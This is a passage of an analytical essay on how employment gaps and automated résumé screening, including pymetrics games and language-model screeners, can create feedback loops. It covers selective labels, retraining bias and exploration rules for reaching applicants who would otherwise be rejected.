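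The result depends on interviews costing little compared with the value of a filled job. Jarosch and Pilossoph chose figures that would tend to exaggerate the harm, such as a high interview cost and short-lived jobs, and still found little. By the same reasoning, the harm should be greatest in occupations where people don't stay long or where assessing an applicant is expensive.

### What 600,000 Swiss applications show

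*Duration Dependence in Finding a Job* (Lalive, Osikominu and colleagues, 2026), a newer analysis, attributes a much larger role to employers' reactions. It uses the Swiss search diaries, which list more than 600,000 applications from 2012 and 2013. People on unemployment benefits had to list every application and its result, and caseworkers checked some entries with employers. Unlike the audits and the Swedish records, the diaries cover offers as well as interviews.

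| | Month 1 | Months 12–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications a month, among everyone still looking | 11 | Just under 10 |
| Applications a month, for the same person over time | 11 | 8 |
| Applications that led to an interview | 5% | 2.5% |
| Interviews that led to an offer | 20% | 25% or more |
| Applications that led to an offer | About 1% | Under 0.7% |
| People who found a job from that month's applications | 7% | 4.5% |

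As a gap in employment lengthens, the chance of an interview halves, while the chance that an interview leads to an offer holds steady or rises slightly. The rise is uncertain because it is not statistically significant when the first two months are excluded. Lalive and colleagues explain it by suggesting that choosy firms stop inviting people with long gaps, while the firms that still invite them have lower requirements and reject fewer of the people they interview.

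The two rows on applications differ because people who end up unemployed for a long time send more applications from the start. As others leave unemployment, these heavy applicants make up more of the group, which hides much of the decline in how many applications each person sends. Someone who sends about four more applications a month than average is also roughly 12% less likely to get an interview, and does worse at interviews.

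Following the same person over time works well for studying applications but badly for studying interviews. Interviews often lead to jobs, so they cluster near the end of a spell of unemployment, just before the person leaves the data. This makes each person's chance of an interview appear to fall less over time than it really does. Cederlöf and Roman's Swedish study compared people with themselves over time. If it has the same problem, employment gaps do more harm in Sweden than its small estimate suggests.

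Lalive and colleagues instead compared people with similar backgrounds and work histories. In that comparison, the chance that an application led to an offer fell by 0.019 percentage points a month. When they also accounted for how many applications each person tended to send, a proxy for differences missing from the records, the fall shrank to 0.005 points and was no longer statistically significant. This favours dynamic selection, but the proxy is imperfect.

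The team therefore fitted a model similar to Jarosch and Pilossoph's, with one major addition: job seekers decide how much to apply. As employers become less willing to interview someone, each application is worth less to her and she sends fewer. The fitted model divides the fall in the job-finding rate as follows:

- 35% comes from reduced search effort by job seekers.
- 26% comes from employers making fewer offers for the same effort.
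- 39% comes from dynamic selection, including 28 points from traits that the records don't show.

Duration dependence, the sum of the first two items, accounts for 61%. In this model, job seekers reduce their effort only in response to employers, so employers' reluctance causes the whole 61%, directly or indirectly. The indirect part is larger. Lalive and colleagues estimate that a 1% fall in the chance of an offer for a given amount of search lowers the job-finding rate by more than 3%, once job seekers have responded by searching less.

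If they are right, a rejection can prolong unemployment even if no employer sees it on a résumé. Petra might send fewer applications because she expects the next employer to hold her gap against her. That would lengthen the gap, and employers would not see why.

People may also cut back their job search for reasons unrelated to employers' use of the gap. They may run out of personal contacts, get used to living on less, or conclude from repeated rejections that they are less able than they thought. In the last case, the applicant herself treats rejection as evidence. When Lalive and colleagues added these mechanisms to the model one at a time, duration dependence still explained 52% to 57% of the decline, but the part due to employers was smaller. The estimate of total duration dependence is therefore fairly robust to these changes, but the claim that employers cause nearly all of it is much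 less secure.

### Which assumptions drive the disagreement

The two models differ most in whether job seekers can change how hard they search. Jarosch and Pilossoph held search effort fixed. They expected that letting it vary would make the gap penalty matter less, since people would search harder early on to avoid long unemployment. The Swiss diaries show effort falling instead, which amplifies the penalty in the newer model. When Lalive and colleagues applied Jarosch and Pilossoph's model and methods to the Swiss data, dynamic selection accounted for 70% to 90% of the decline, so differences between the American and Swiss job markets can't explain most of the disagreement.

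To let effort vary, Lalive and colleagues had to make the strong assumption that a person's ability is perfectly tied to how effective and how burdensome her applications are. In their fitted model, the least able people apply the most. The diaries support such a link, because people who apply more do worse with employers, but they can't show that it is perfect. A good bookkeeper who applies widely because she has no savings would look less able in the model than she is.

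The models also differ on whether a less able worker could ever succeed at a choosy firm. Jarosch and Pilossoph assume that she couldn't, so an interview there would be wasted on her. In Baydur and Xu's *Statistical Discrimination and Duration Dependence in a Semistructural Model* (2024), the result of an interview is partly luck. Each interview reveals how well the worker suits that particular job, and low-skill workers sometimes do suit it. Some firms in the model interview everyone at no cost, while others pay for interviews and are choosy about whom they invite.

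Baydur and Xu show that making all interviews free would raise the job-finding rate of the long-term unemployed, and that the proportional increase would be the product of two ratios. The first is the number of choosy firms relative to the number that interview everyone. The second is a low-skill worker's chance of passing an interview at a choosy firm relative to her chance elsewhere. If the two kinds of firm are equally common and she is half as likely to pass at a choosy one, the rate rises by 50% (1 × 0.5). If she can never pass at a choosy firm, as Jarosch and Pilossoph assume, the rate does not rise, however many choosy firms there are.

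Baydur and Xu fitted the model to American household survey data and found that free interviews would substantially raise job finding among the long-term unemployed. They infer the size of the effect by comparing the job-finding rates of people at around six months of unemployment and people out of work for longer. They estimate that only about 10% of those still looking at six months are high-skill workers, so they attribute most of the remaining difference to choosy firms gradually withdrawing. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that fading skills mattered mainly for people in the middle of a spell of unemployment, while employers' use of the employment gap mattered for those who had been out of work longest.

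Lalive and colleagues also tested a version of this idea. Their model fit the Swiss data no better when they allowed less able workers to sometimes qualify at demanding firms. This is evidence against the mechanism in Switzerland, but it doesn't settle whether the mechanism operates in the United States, because the two teams used different data and different kinds of evidence.

Andreas Mueller and Johannes Spinnewijn (2023) appear to disagree with the Swiss split, partly because they measure something different. Using Swedish administrative records, they predicted each person's chance of finding a job within six months from traits that do not change during unemployment. Lalive and colleagues report that changes in the mix of these traits explained at least 49% of the decline in that chance over the first six months of unemployment, and 36% over the next six. But a prediction made at the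 start of a spell already includes the average harm that the coming months of unemployment will do. If people with Petra's background tend to meet employers who penalise gaps, their predicted chances are low partly for that reason, and the method counts the harm as selection.

In the Swiss model, the least able make up 69% of the population and 79% of the long-term unemployed. The long-term unemployed are therefore a selected group, even though duration dependence causes most of the decline.

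The models by Jarosch and Pilossoph, Baydur and Xu, and Lalive and colleagues all assume that employers know how able people are, on average, at each length of gap, so their estimates leave out any harm from double counting. In the bookkeeping example, an employer who treats four rejections as four separate tests puts the applicant's chance of being able at 13%, when the correct figure is 38%. If that employer interviews only people with a chance of at least 15%, it will wrongly turn her away. Interviews lost this way would have led to jobs more often than Jarosch and Pilossoph's calculation allows.

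## Do automated screeners carry rejections from one employer to another?

Screening software can link one employer's rejection to the next in two ways. An employer can set its software to reject anyone whose employment gap exceeds a limit, so the months that earlier rejections add to an applicant's gap automatically count against her. Or several employers can buy their screening from the same supplier, so whatever caused her first rejection is likely to cause others, even if her gap never changes.

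### Filters that reject on the gap itself

The best-known figure on filtering out applicants with employment gaps comes from Fuller, Raman and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Workers*, a report by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture. In early 2020 they surveyed 2,275 executives at firms with at least 50 employees, about a third each from the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Executives marked which criteria their firm's recruitment management system (software that scores candidates and automates parts of recruiting) used to rank applicants or to filter them out at the first stage. One criterion was employment gaps, with a "7-month period without work" as the example. For low- and middle-skill jobs, 48% answered that their system filtered people out on this basis.

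Fuller and colleagues overstate this as "almost half the companies surveyed". The question went only to executives whose firms used such a system to rank or filter applicants. About 63% of firms had one, and about 94% of those used it to rank or filter applicants for these jobs, so the 48% amounts to roughly 28% of all the firms surveyed (0.63 × 0.94 × 0.48). The 48% also pools the three countries, so it is not a figure for American employers. The software was more common in the United States (75% of firms) than in Britain (58%) or Germany (54%).

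News coverage tended to present the filters as a malfunction. ERE, a trade publication for recruiters, quoted a headline in The Verge about software "mistakenly rejecting millions of viable job candidates" and objected that the software had made no mistake, because employers had chosen the filters and most of them knew the harm. The survey supports the claim that most employers knew fairly well. Among executives whose firms had the software, 94% thought it screened out low- and middle-skill applicants who could do the job but didn't match the exact criteria. That figure includes people who answered only "sometimes", and the question covered job criteria in general, not gaps in particular. ERE also regretted that nobody had asked employers why they kept using filters they knew to be harmful. Fuller and colleagues partly explain this by reporting that employers believe people with recent experience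 have better skills, and that they buy the software to save recruiters time.

The trade criticism matters for the loop because a filter like this uses a limit that someone typed in and could take out, rather than a model trained on data. While the limit is in place, a disadvantage that would otherwise grow gradually with time out of work becomes an automatic rejection. Petra was six months out of work when she applied to the haulage firm. A month later, every firm with this filter would reject her before a recruiter opened her application, whether she had spent the time looking for work, nursing a parent or recovering from an operation.

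If 28% of firms rejected everyone with an employment gap longer than six months and the rest ignored gaps, a résumé audit should find that callbacks drop sharply at six months, by about 28%, provided the filtering firms were otherwise as likely to reply as the others. Farber's 2016 audit found no drop, and its margin of error is probably too small to hide one that large. The larger team's 2019 audit fits the filtering explanation better because it found a drop at one year, though recruiters alone could have caused it. Six-month filters also can't explain all of the decline that Kroft and colleagues found, because much of it came before six months.

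These comparisons are loose, partly because the audits took place years before the survey. The survey is also old, recording what executives believed about their systems in January and February 2020, before recruiters had large language models to read applications. Nobody checked their answers against the software's settings. A companion survey covered 8,720 people who were or had been out of work or short of hours. Of these, 30% named gaps as a criterion that kept them from finding work or longer hours, second only to years of experience, though they could not see the filters either.

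### Many employers with one vendor

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many employers screen with the same or similar models. The main evidence on its effects in hiring comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from pymetrics, a company that built screening models for large employers. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Each applicant had a single identifier, so the researchers could follow the same person across employers, which they could not have done with an audit or one firm's records.

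Pymetrics assessed applicants using 12 or 16 short online games rather than résumés. The games were designed to measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each role, the company trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from randomly chosen people in Pymetrics' database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5.

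Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection, although the employer made the final decision and the records don't show it. The assumption is reasonable for most of these jobs because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for people to read. It would be less safe for a small employer, where recruiters sometimes shortlist people from the bottom half of a ranking.

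The vendor's system linked employers partly because some of them used the same models. The team found 42 models that more than one company used, connecting 142 pairs of employers. Anyone who applied to both employers in a pair got the same score from both, so the second application gave them no second chance. This rarely happened, because few people applied to two employers that used the same model.

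Stored results affected many more people. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics kept each applicant's results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. The models all used these same results, though they weighted them differently.

Suppose Petra plays the games one evening in early January with a fever. Every pymetrics client she applies to before December will judge her on that session. If Kroft's audit is right, one bad session could keep her score low through the whole period in which a longer employment gap does the most damage. The growing gap would not lower her pymetrics score further, because the models used only the games, but other employers would see it on her résumé. If one of them treated her rejections as the results of separate tests, it would be counting the same session many times.

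### How often the same person fails everywhere

Among people who applied to four positions, about 10% got no recommendation at all. Among those who applied to ten, it was 4%. Bommasani and colleagues call this *systemic rejection* and compare it with what would happen if each position's decision were independent of the others. In that case, an applicant's chance of failing everywhere is the product of the rejection rates at the positions she applied to:

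*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ.

If rejections were independent and every position had the average rejection rate of 0.418, the chance of being rejected from all four positions would be about 3%, and from all ten about 0.02%. The team used each position's actual rate instead of the average, and found more systemic rejection than independence predicts at every number of applications. The people affected are a small minority of those in the data. Most people applied only once, and just over half a million applied more than once.

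It is harder to say how much of the excess comes from the shared software. Employers who agree about which applicants are weak will tend to reject the same people even if they share nothing, so more applicants will be rejected everywhere than independent decisions would predict. Suppose a tenth of applicants have a 91% chance of rejection at any position, and everyone else has a 37% chance. The average is still about 42%. With no shared software or stored results, about 4% of applicants would be rejected from all ten positions and about 9% from all four, close to what the team observed.

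Bommasani and colleagues argue that the excess is peculiar to a central vendor. For comparison, they used a résumé audit in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. They grouped the résumés that shared a name and other traits, treated each group as one applicant, and counted how often an applicant got no callbacks at all. The counts were close to what independent decisions would produce (p = 0.69). Some of those companies probably used screening software too, but not all from one supplier.

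The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline's team deliberately made its résumés about equally attractive, apart from the traits under study. The audit therefore contained hardly any weak applicants that several employers would each reject, and employers' decisions would have looked nearly independent whether or not they judge real applicants alike. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no outside measure of how good the pymetrics applicants were or of how well the models picked people who would succeed.

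Stored results must cause some of the excess, since any luck in a person's one session repeats across all her applications. How much they cause is unknown. Results from people who played again after the 330 days could help settle this. If many who had failed everywhere then did well, luck would explain much of the excess.

### Whether applying more widely helps

Screening software lets researchers see how an applicant would have done at places she never applied to, which an ordinary study can't show, because a model always gives the same score for the same game results. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run the stored results of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and got usable results for 939 people. All of them passed some models, and the least successful passed 52, or about 11%.

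So everyone in the sample was acceptable to at least one model, but nobody applies for 495 kinds of job. For a more realistic test, the team limited each person to models that had assessed someone who also applied where she did. That left an average of 145 models per person, from which the team drew different numbers at random to represent applications. It took 25 applications for the share of people rejected by every drawn model to fall below 0.1%. If rejections had been independent, it would have taken 10.

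These are simulated applications, and 0.1% of 939 people is about one person, so the exact figure of 25 is less reliable than the finding that it is well above 10. A recommendation also only gets an application in front of a recruiter. Still, extra applications take time, which lengthens an employment gap. The newly unemployed people in the Swiss search diaries sent about 11 applications a month. At that pace, an applicant who needed 25 attempts instead of 10 would search for about six weeks longer, or more if some of her applications went to employers outside the vendor's client list.

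The records also show that rejections fell unevenly by race. Under American guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate can prompt an investigation if the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, well within the limit. But about 11% of individual positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. About 5% of positions failed for Asian applicants, and those received 15% of Asian applicants' applications. Pymetrics had tried to remove such differences from each model, and the games contained no direct information about race. The figures cover only the minority of applicants who reported their race.

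### What language models do with a gap

If many employers used the same general-purpose language model to read applications, it could link them much as pymetrics did. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use these models without adapting them for hiring, but add that reliable figures are hard to get because firms keep this secret. Unlike the pymetrics games, a résumé shows an employment gap, but the loop from the earlier sections can run through such a model only if the model marks applicants down for the gap.

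When asked directly, current models tend to give answers that favour people with employment gaps. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the statement that a candidate with a gap performs as well on the job as one without, and also gave them the opposite statement. It repeated this in 12 languages with varied instructions, and scored the answers from −2 (strongly against people with gaps) to +2 (strongly in their favour). All ten models scored above zero, from 0.34 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 1.78 for GPT-5.2. On average, the answers from three models, including DeepSeek V3.2, did not affirm that people with gaps do equally well, but did reject the claim that they do worse. Guey and colleagues declined to call any of this a bias, because they knew of no study establishing how people with gaps perform once hired.

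A model's answer to a general question about employment gaps is poor evidence of how it will score a résumé that has one. The answer may not match the scores, just as a manager can sincerely believe that gaps don't matter and still pick the candidate without one. A better test is a résumé audit, in which the model scores two résumés that differ only in the gap.

Very little work of this kind exists. *MSBA research examines bias in AI résumé screening* (Moone, 2026) describes the closest, a small student project at the University of Illinois. Shatakshi Bhatnagar was helping a consultancy build a résumé-matching tool and wondered what biases the tool's language model might have. Her team wrote 20 job descriptions in fields such as marketing, software and security, and made five versions of a résumé for each: a baseline, one with an unexplained gap of a year or two, and others with different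 wording, more or less prestigious names, or extra keywords. The model clearly scored the résumés with gaps lower. It also penalised keyword stuffing, while wording and prestige made no significant difference.

This result contradicts the reassuring answers that models give to direct questions, but it is weak evidence for a general claim. Moone does not report the size of the penalty or which model the team tested. A two-year gap can also leave a résumé with two years less experience unless the researchers add that experience elsewhere, and Moone does not mention whether they did. The shortest gap was a year, so the result does not apply to the early months, where Kroft's audit and the others disagree most.

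Older evidence doesn't separate the effect of an employment gap from the effect of its cause. In NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* (2023), a team led by Siddharth Garg added statements about parental leave to real résumés and asked three chatbots whether each résumé belonged in a given job category. The statements often led Claude to the wrong answer, misled GPT-3.5 somewhat less often, and didn't affect Bard. All three models have long since been replaced. The chatbots were also sorting résumés rather than ranking them, and they may have reacted to parenthood, or to a personal detail in an unusual place, rather than to the missing months. In a further test on an open model, Alpaca, the reasons for rejection included that information about maternity leave was irrelevant to the job and "could be seen as a liability".

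The large audits of 2026 don't test the effect of résumé gaps. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) put tens of thousands of paired résumés through each of 14 models, changing the names to signal race or gender. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) collected 16,800 evaluations from four open-weight models, adding and removing qualifications. Castleman and colleagues varied both qualifications and demographic signals, and found that newer and larger models were better at choosing the stronger candidate, with Claude Sonnet 4 choosing correctly about 96% of the time. Any of these designs could test gaps if the researchers changed one date on the résumés.

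They would have to separate the effect of the gap from the effect of changing the résumé at all. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested whether a model's preference between two candidates stays the same when their résumés change in ways unrelated to ability. Chen and Xiao invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and rewrote each résumé in several ways, such as using paragraphs instead of bullet points or adding the layout errors that file conversion produces. Six small open models scored every version. Rewriting changed the model's preference in 29% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the model. Even the model that was best at recognising the stronger candidate changed its preference in about 30%.

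A fifth of those comparisons were between equally qualified candidates, where a change doesn't reduce accuracy, and bigger models may well be more consistent. But an auditor who only adds a gap and sees the score fall could be measuring sensitivity to layout. To show that the gap itself matters, the auditor needs a drop larger than the changes that harmless rewriting produces.

Applicants can still be rejected repeatedly when scores are unsteady. If Petra sends the same file to five employers who use the same model with similar instructions, a layout that happens to score badly will probably hurt her all five times, much as one evening of games would. If she rewrites her résumé for each job, the five scores will depend less on one another.

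### The missing record

To observe the whole loop, a researcher would need to follow one person from an automated rejection, through the longer employment gap it caused, to a lower score from a later automated screener. None of the main sources covers all three steps.

| Evidence | Follows real people between employers | Shows the employment gap | Shows that software made the decision | Shows later interviews or jobs |
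|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé audits | No | Yes | No | No |
| Swedish and Swiss search records | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pymetrics records | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Language-model tests | No | In a few cases | Yes | No |

The pymetrics records are the closest evidence on software. They include people whom one employer after another rejected based on the same games, but they don't show whether those people stayed unemployed for longer or whether the extra time later counted against them. Bommasani and colleagues warn that systemic rejection could lengthen unemployment and so lead to fewer interviews. For the effect on interviews, though, they rely on the audits by Kroft's and Farber's teams, which can't show whether a program or a recruiter made the decision.

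The missing data are split between screening vendors, which hold the scores, and public employment services, which hold the dates on which people lost and found work. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that government agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, since few companies are likely to hand them over as pymetrics did. Someone would then have to match those records to each person's unemployment history, which raises privacy problems that neither kind of record poses alone.

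## What does a screener learn if it never sees how rejected people would have done?

The pymetrics records show whom the models turned down, but nobody knows how those people would have done in the jobs. Nearly every employer lacks the same information about the people it rejects. The wholesaler will find out within months if it hires a poor bookkeeper, but its records won't show whether it rejected a good one.

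Selective labels, the outcomes that exist only for people a screener accepted, also change what a model estimates. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, set out the difference. Let *X* stand for an applicant's features, *Y* = 1 for success and *D* = 1 for acceptance. The firm wants the first of these quantities, but its records give it the second:

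P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) and P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1).

A screener trained only on accepted people learns the chance that an applicant succeeds given that somebody had already judged her worth accepting. This can differ from the chance of success among all applicants with the same recorded data if recruiters noticed something that the data leave out. If the firm always rejects a certain kind of applicant, the chance of success after acceptance is undefined for that group, and the model can only extrapolate from people who are unlike them.

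Courts face the same problem with bail. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, a court that detains a defendant before trial never learns whether he would have turned up in court or committed another crime.

Some firms record every rejected applicant as a failure, which hides the fact that no one saw how those applicants would have done. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, recommends marking their outcomes as missing.

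### Stopping after a few bad results

Suppose a firm starts interviewing people with long employment gaps, and will continue only while at least half of them do well. The true success rate is 60%, so the firm should continue. It checks the results after five interviews. There is a 32% chance that two or fewer people have done well, in which case the firm stops for good. If it waits for twenty interviews before checking, the chance that fewer than half have done well is 13%.

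Checking repeatedly makes a wrong stop more likely, because one bad run at any point is enough.

| When the firm checks | Chance that it wrongly stops |
|---|---|
| Once, after 20 interviews | 13% |
| After 20 interviews, then after every one | 29% |
| Once, after 5 interviews | 32% |
| After 5 interviews, then after every one | 53% |
| After every interview from the first | 67% |

Mistakes in a group's favour, by contrast, tend to correct themselves. If the true rate were 40%, the firm would have the same 32% chance of being misled by its first five interviews, this time into continuing. But it would then see more results, and if it kept checking, the observed rate would eventually fall below half. A mistake against a group can last indefinitely because the firm stops seeing results.

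An employer can use such a rule without being foolish or prejudiced. *Endogenous Learning and the Persistence of Employer Biases in the Labor Market* (Lepage, 2020) presents a model in which profit-maximising employers stop hiring from a group when their estimate of its productivity falls below a cutoff. *Experience-Based Discrimination* (Lepage, 2024) reports evidence from an experimental labour market that supports the model's main predictions.

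Human managers seem to behave this way. In *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, Benson and Lepage (2025) studied the administrative records of a large American retailer. Managers who had bad early experiences with Black hires later hired substantially fewer Black workers, and the decline persisted. Software that pools results from many managers would be less exposed to one manager's bad luck, but its mistakes would affect every branch.

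In Komiyama and Noda's model (*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, 2020), firms likewise learn by hiring and don't look ahead. They often underestimate minority workers indefinitely, even if the minority is only slightly smaller than the majority.

### Why retraining may not help

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example of how retraining can make the error worse. Suppose every applicant would do the job well. One in ten has trait A and the rest have trait B. The model has a single adjustable number, which raises the scores of people with trait A and lowers those of people with trait B by the same amount. The firm accepts anyone who scores at least 50%.

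Fitting the model to everybody's true outcomes would set the number at zero. Everyone would score 50%, and the firm would accept them all. But if the number starts even slightly above zero, only people with trait A get in. They all succeed, so retraining pushes the number to its upper limit. If that limit is 3, people with trait A score 95% and people with trait B score 5%. The firm now rejects nine-tenths of a pool in which everyone is suitable, and every result it sees confirms the model.

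The model in this example is unusually crude, since a model with separate numbers for the two traits could raise A's score without lowering B's. But the example shows that the error can arise even if the applicants themselves don't change.

Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, use *censoring* for the case where a system rejects everyone with certain features in every round, so that their outcomes never enter the data. They describe four ways for it to start:

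- The first training set leaves out successful members of a group.
- The records for a group contain more errors.
- The firm raises its threshold for a while, for example during a recession.
- The features change, or the firm stops collecting one that the model uses.

In the third case, the firm may lower its threshold again and still reject the group, because the model has since been retrained on data that includes no one from that group.

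Chien and colleagues simulated a lender that retrained its model over twelve rounds, with 100 new applicants in each. One group made up 15% of the population, and the first training set contained none of its successful members. The lender never approved anyone from this group. When the first training set was representative, it approved about 59% of them.

The lender would not have seen the problem in its own figures. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The table compares the AUC on the cases the lender collected with the AUC on the whole population.

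| First training set | AUC on collected cases | AUC on everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Left out the group's successes | 0.795 | 0.671 |
| Representative | 0.779 | 0.777 |

The lender with the faulty model looked slightly better on the data it had. Fairness checks can mislead for the same reason. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that a fairness measure that depends on outcomes is a flawed target if it compares groups only among accepted people.

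The people a lender keeps refusing may be people who would default, in which case it is right to refuse them. But the lender can't tell from its data whether that is true or whether it is turning away people who would repay.

### When two identical groups end up apart

In the interview example, the firm stopped because a run of bad luck made it pessimistic. Baek and Makhdoumi, in *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, show that hiring from a group can also dwindle when the firm has an accurate view of the group's average skill. It is enough that the firm judges individuals less accurately when it has recently hired few people from their group.

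In their model, skill in each group averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The firm sees each applicant's skill plus random noise with variance σ². It knows how noisy its information is, so it discounts what it sees by dividing by 1 + σ². If σ² is 1, for instance, an applicant who appears to have a skill of 2 gets an estimate of 1. The firm hires everyone whose estimate is above a bar τ. When the noise is greater, estimates bunch closer to the average and fewer people clear the bar:

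share hired = 1 − Φ(τ√(1 + σ²)),

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Hiring then determines how noisy the firm's information will be in the next round. In the simplest version, for a group of size *P*,

next σ² = 1 ÷ (*P* × share hired).

Baek and Makhdoumi plot a setting with *P* = 12 and τ = 1, where the tipping point is a variance of about 2.0. Suppose two groups are equally skilled and the firm is not prejudiced against either. If one group starts at a variance of 1.9, the firm hires 4.4% of its applicants in the first round, and this rises to a steady 6.7%. If the other starts at 2.1, the firm hires 3.9% in the first round, about 1% in the tenth and practically nobody in the twelfth.

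Small groups are more vulnerable because the same hiring rate yields fewer examples. If *P* falls from 12 to 11 in this setting, the steady state with hiring disappears, and hiring declines to zero from any starting point.

A temporary programme has a lasting effect only if it brings the variance below the tipping point. Suppose hiring from the group of 12 has stopped. If the firm hires 5% of its applicants in a single round, the variance falls to 1.67, which is below the tipping point, and hiring then sustains itself. If it instead hires 4% in each of ten rounds, it hires eight times as many people, but the variance never falls below 2.08 and hiring collapses when the programme ends.

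This contrast depends on old data losing their value. Baek and Makhdoumi assume that only recent hires help the firm judge new applicants, because jobs change and employees leave. If data never expired, the firm would learn more from ten rounds at 4% than from one round at 5%. They also set the bar above the average applicant, which is reasonable where firms hire a small minority. They found the same split between steady hiring and none in a simulation that did not build in their rule for noise, where the firm predicts skill from applicants' features.

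### Predictive policing

In an influential early analysis of such loops, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and co-authors modelled software that tells police where to patrol as an urn of balls in two colours, one for each district. Each day the police draw a ball to decide where to go, and if they find a crime they add another ball of that colour. Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 11% of days in one district and 10% in the other. Over time, the share of patrols in the first district approaches 100%, even though crime is only slightly more common there. If the two rates are equal, the split depends on chance and on the number of balls of each colour at the start.

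The urn model goes wrong because it counts discovered crimes without adjusting for how often police patrolled each district. The proposed correction gives less weight to crimes found in heavily patrolled districts. A hiring model that uses success rates avoids this error, since hiring more people from one group doesn't by itself raise that group's rate. But once an employer stops hiring from a group, it gets no new records with which to update that group's rate, and reweighting can't make up for missing records.

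### How biased selection can favour the people it harmed

Rambachan and Roth (2020) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that, under certain conditions, a model trained on people chosen by prejudiced managers reverses the managers' prejudice. The more biased the managers were against a group, the more the model favours it.

Suppose two groups of applicants have identical résumés and the same mix of abilities. In each group, a third are strong, with an 80% chance of success, a third are middling, with a 50% chance, and a third are weak, with a 20% chance. A manager can tell them apart at the interview, but nobody records her impressions. She hires the strong and middling applicants from group A, but only the strong ones from group B. The people hired from A succeed 65% of the time, and those from B 80%. A model trained on these outcomes, with only the résumé and the group as inputs, will therefore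 score applicants from group B higher.

The choice of training target determines whether this reversal occurs.

| What the model learns to predict | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|
| Success, among people hired | 65% | 80% |
| Whether the manager hires the person | 67% | 33% |
| Success, with everyone rejected counted as a failure | 43% | 27% |
| True success rate in the whole group | 50% | 50% |

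With the second and third targets, the model inherits the manager's bias. Rambachan and Roth cite several papers reporting that developers of hiring software commonly train their models on the human decision.

The reversal requires all of the following:

- The firm records outcomes only for people it accepted, and trains only on those outcomes.
- The screener held the group to a higher standard.
- The screener used relevant information that is missing from the data.
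- The recorded outcome is free of bias.
- The model can see who belongs to the group, or can work it out from other features.

Rambachan and Roth checked the result using records of more than 350,000 searches by New York police from 2008 to 2013. There, the bias was towards searching Black pedestrians on weaker grounds, which would make those searched less risky on average. They selectively deleted searches to create datasets with different degrees of bias. As the bias grew, a model trained on whether searches found contraband placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while models trained on the other two targets placed more of them there.

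The proof assumes unlimited data. If managers hire only three people from a group, those three may well be excellent, but the model has so little data that chance can easily outweigh the reversal. If managers hire nobody from the group, the model has no outcomes from which to learn the reversal.

The reversal also might not last. Once the model replaces the manager and selects on the résumé and group alone, about 50% of its hires from group B will succeed, not 80%. Errors in applicants' favour get corrected because the firm hires those applicants and sees how they perform. Here, retraining on the failures will lower the estimate.

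The effect of prejudice against employment gaps depends largely on the stage of hiring at which it operates. If the wholesaler interviews people with gaps but expects more of them, those it hires will be unusually good, and a model trained on their performance may rate gaps too favourably. If it rejects most of their applications because of the gap, the few who get through will not have impressed anyone more than other applicants did, so the reversal won't occur.

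### Accepting people in order to learn about them

*Exploration* means accepting some people the model is uncertain about to learn how they do. The simplest method is to accept, at random, a few applicants it would otherwise reject, which can also test for feedback. In the simulation by Chien and colleagues, approving 1% of rejected applicants at random raised the excluded group's approval rate from zero to about 15%, still far below the 59% it had with representative data.

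Accepting rejected applicants at random is a slow way to learn about an excluded group when that group is small. If the group makes up 1% of rejected applicants and the firm randomly accepts 1% of all rejected applicants, only one in 10,000 rejected applicants will provide an outcome for that group.

An *upper-confidence-bound* rule directs exploration to the people about whom the model knows least. It works as follows:

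1. Estimate each applicant's chance of success from past outcomes.
2. Calculate how uncertain that estimate is. Uncertainty is greater for people whose features are rare in the training data.
3. Add a bonus in proportion to the uncertainty.
4. Interview the people with the highest totals.
5. Add their outcomes to the data, retrain the model and repeat.

Suppose the haulage firm's model has data on few people with gaps like Petra's, so its estimate of 0.39 for her has a standard error of 0.08. With a multiplier of 1.96, the usual value for a 95% confidence interval, her total is 0.39 + 1.96 × 0.08, or about 0.55. Another applicant has an estimate of 0.45 with a standard error of only 0.01, because the firm has hired many people like him. His total is about 0.47. If the firm interviews everyone above 0.50, it will interview Petra and reject him, although his estimate is higher.

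The bonus shrinks as evidence builds up. If people with long gaps do well, the estimates for them rise and they no longer need the bonus. If they do badly, the firm stops interviewing them, but now it has good evidence for doing so.

### *Hiring as Exploration*

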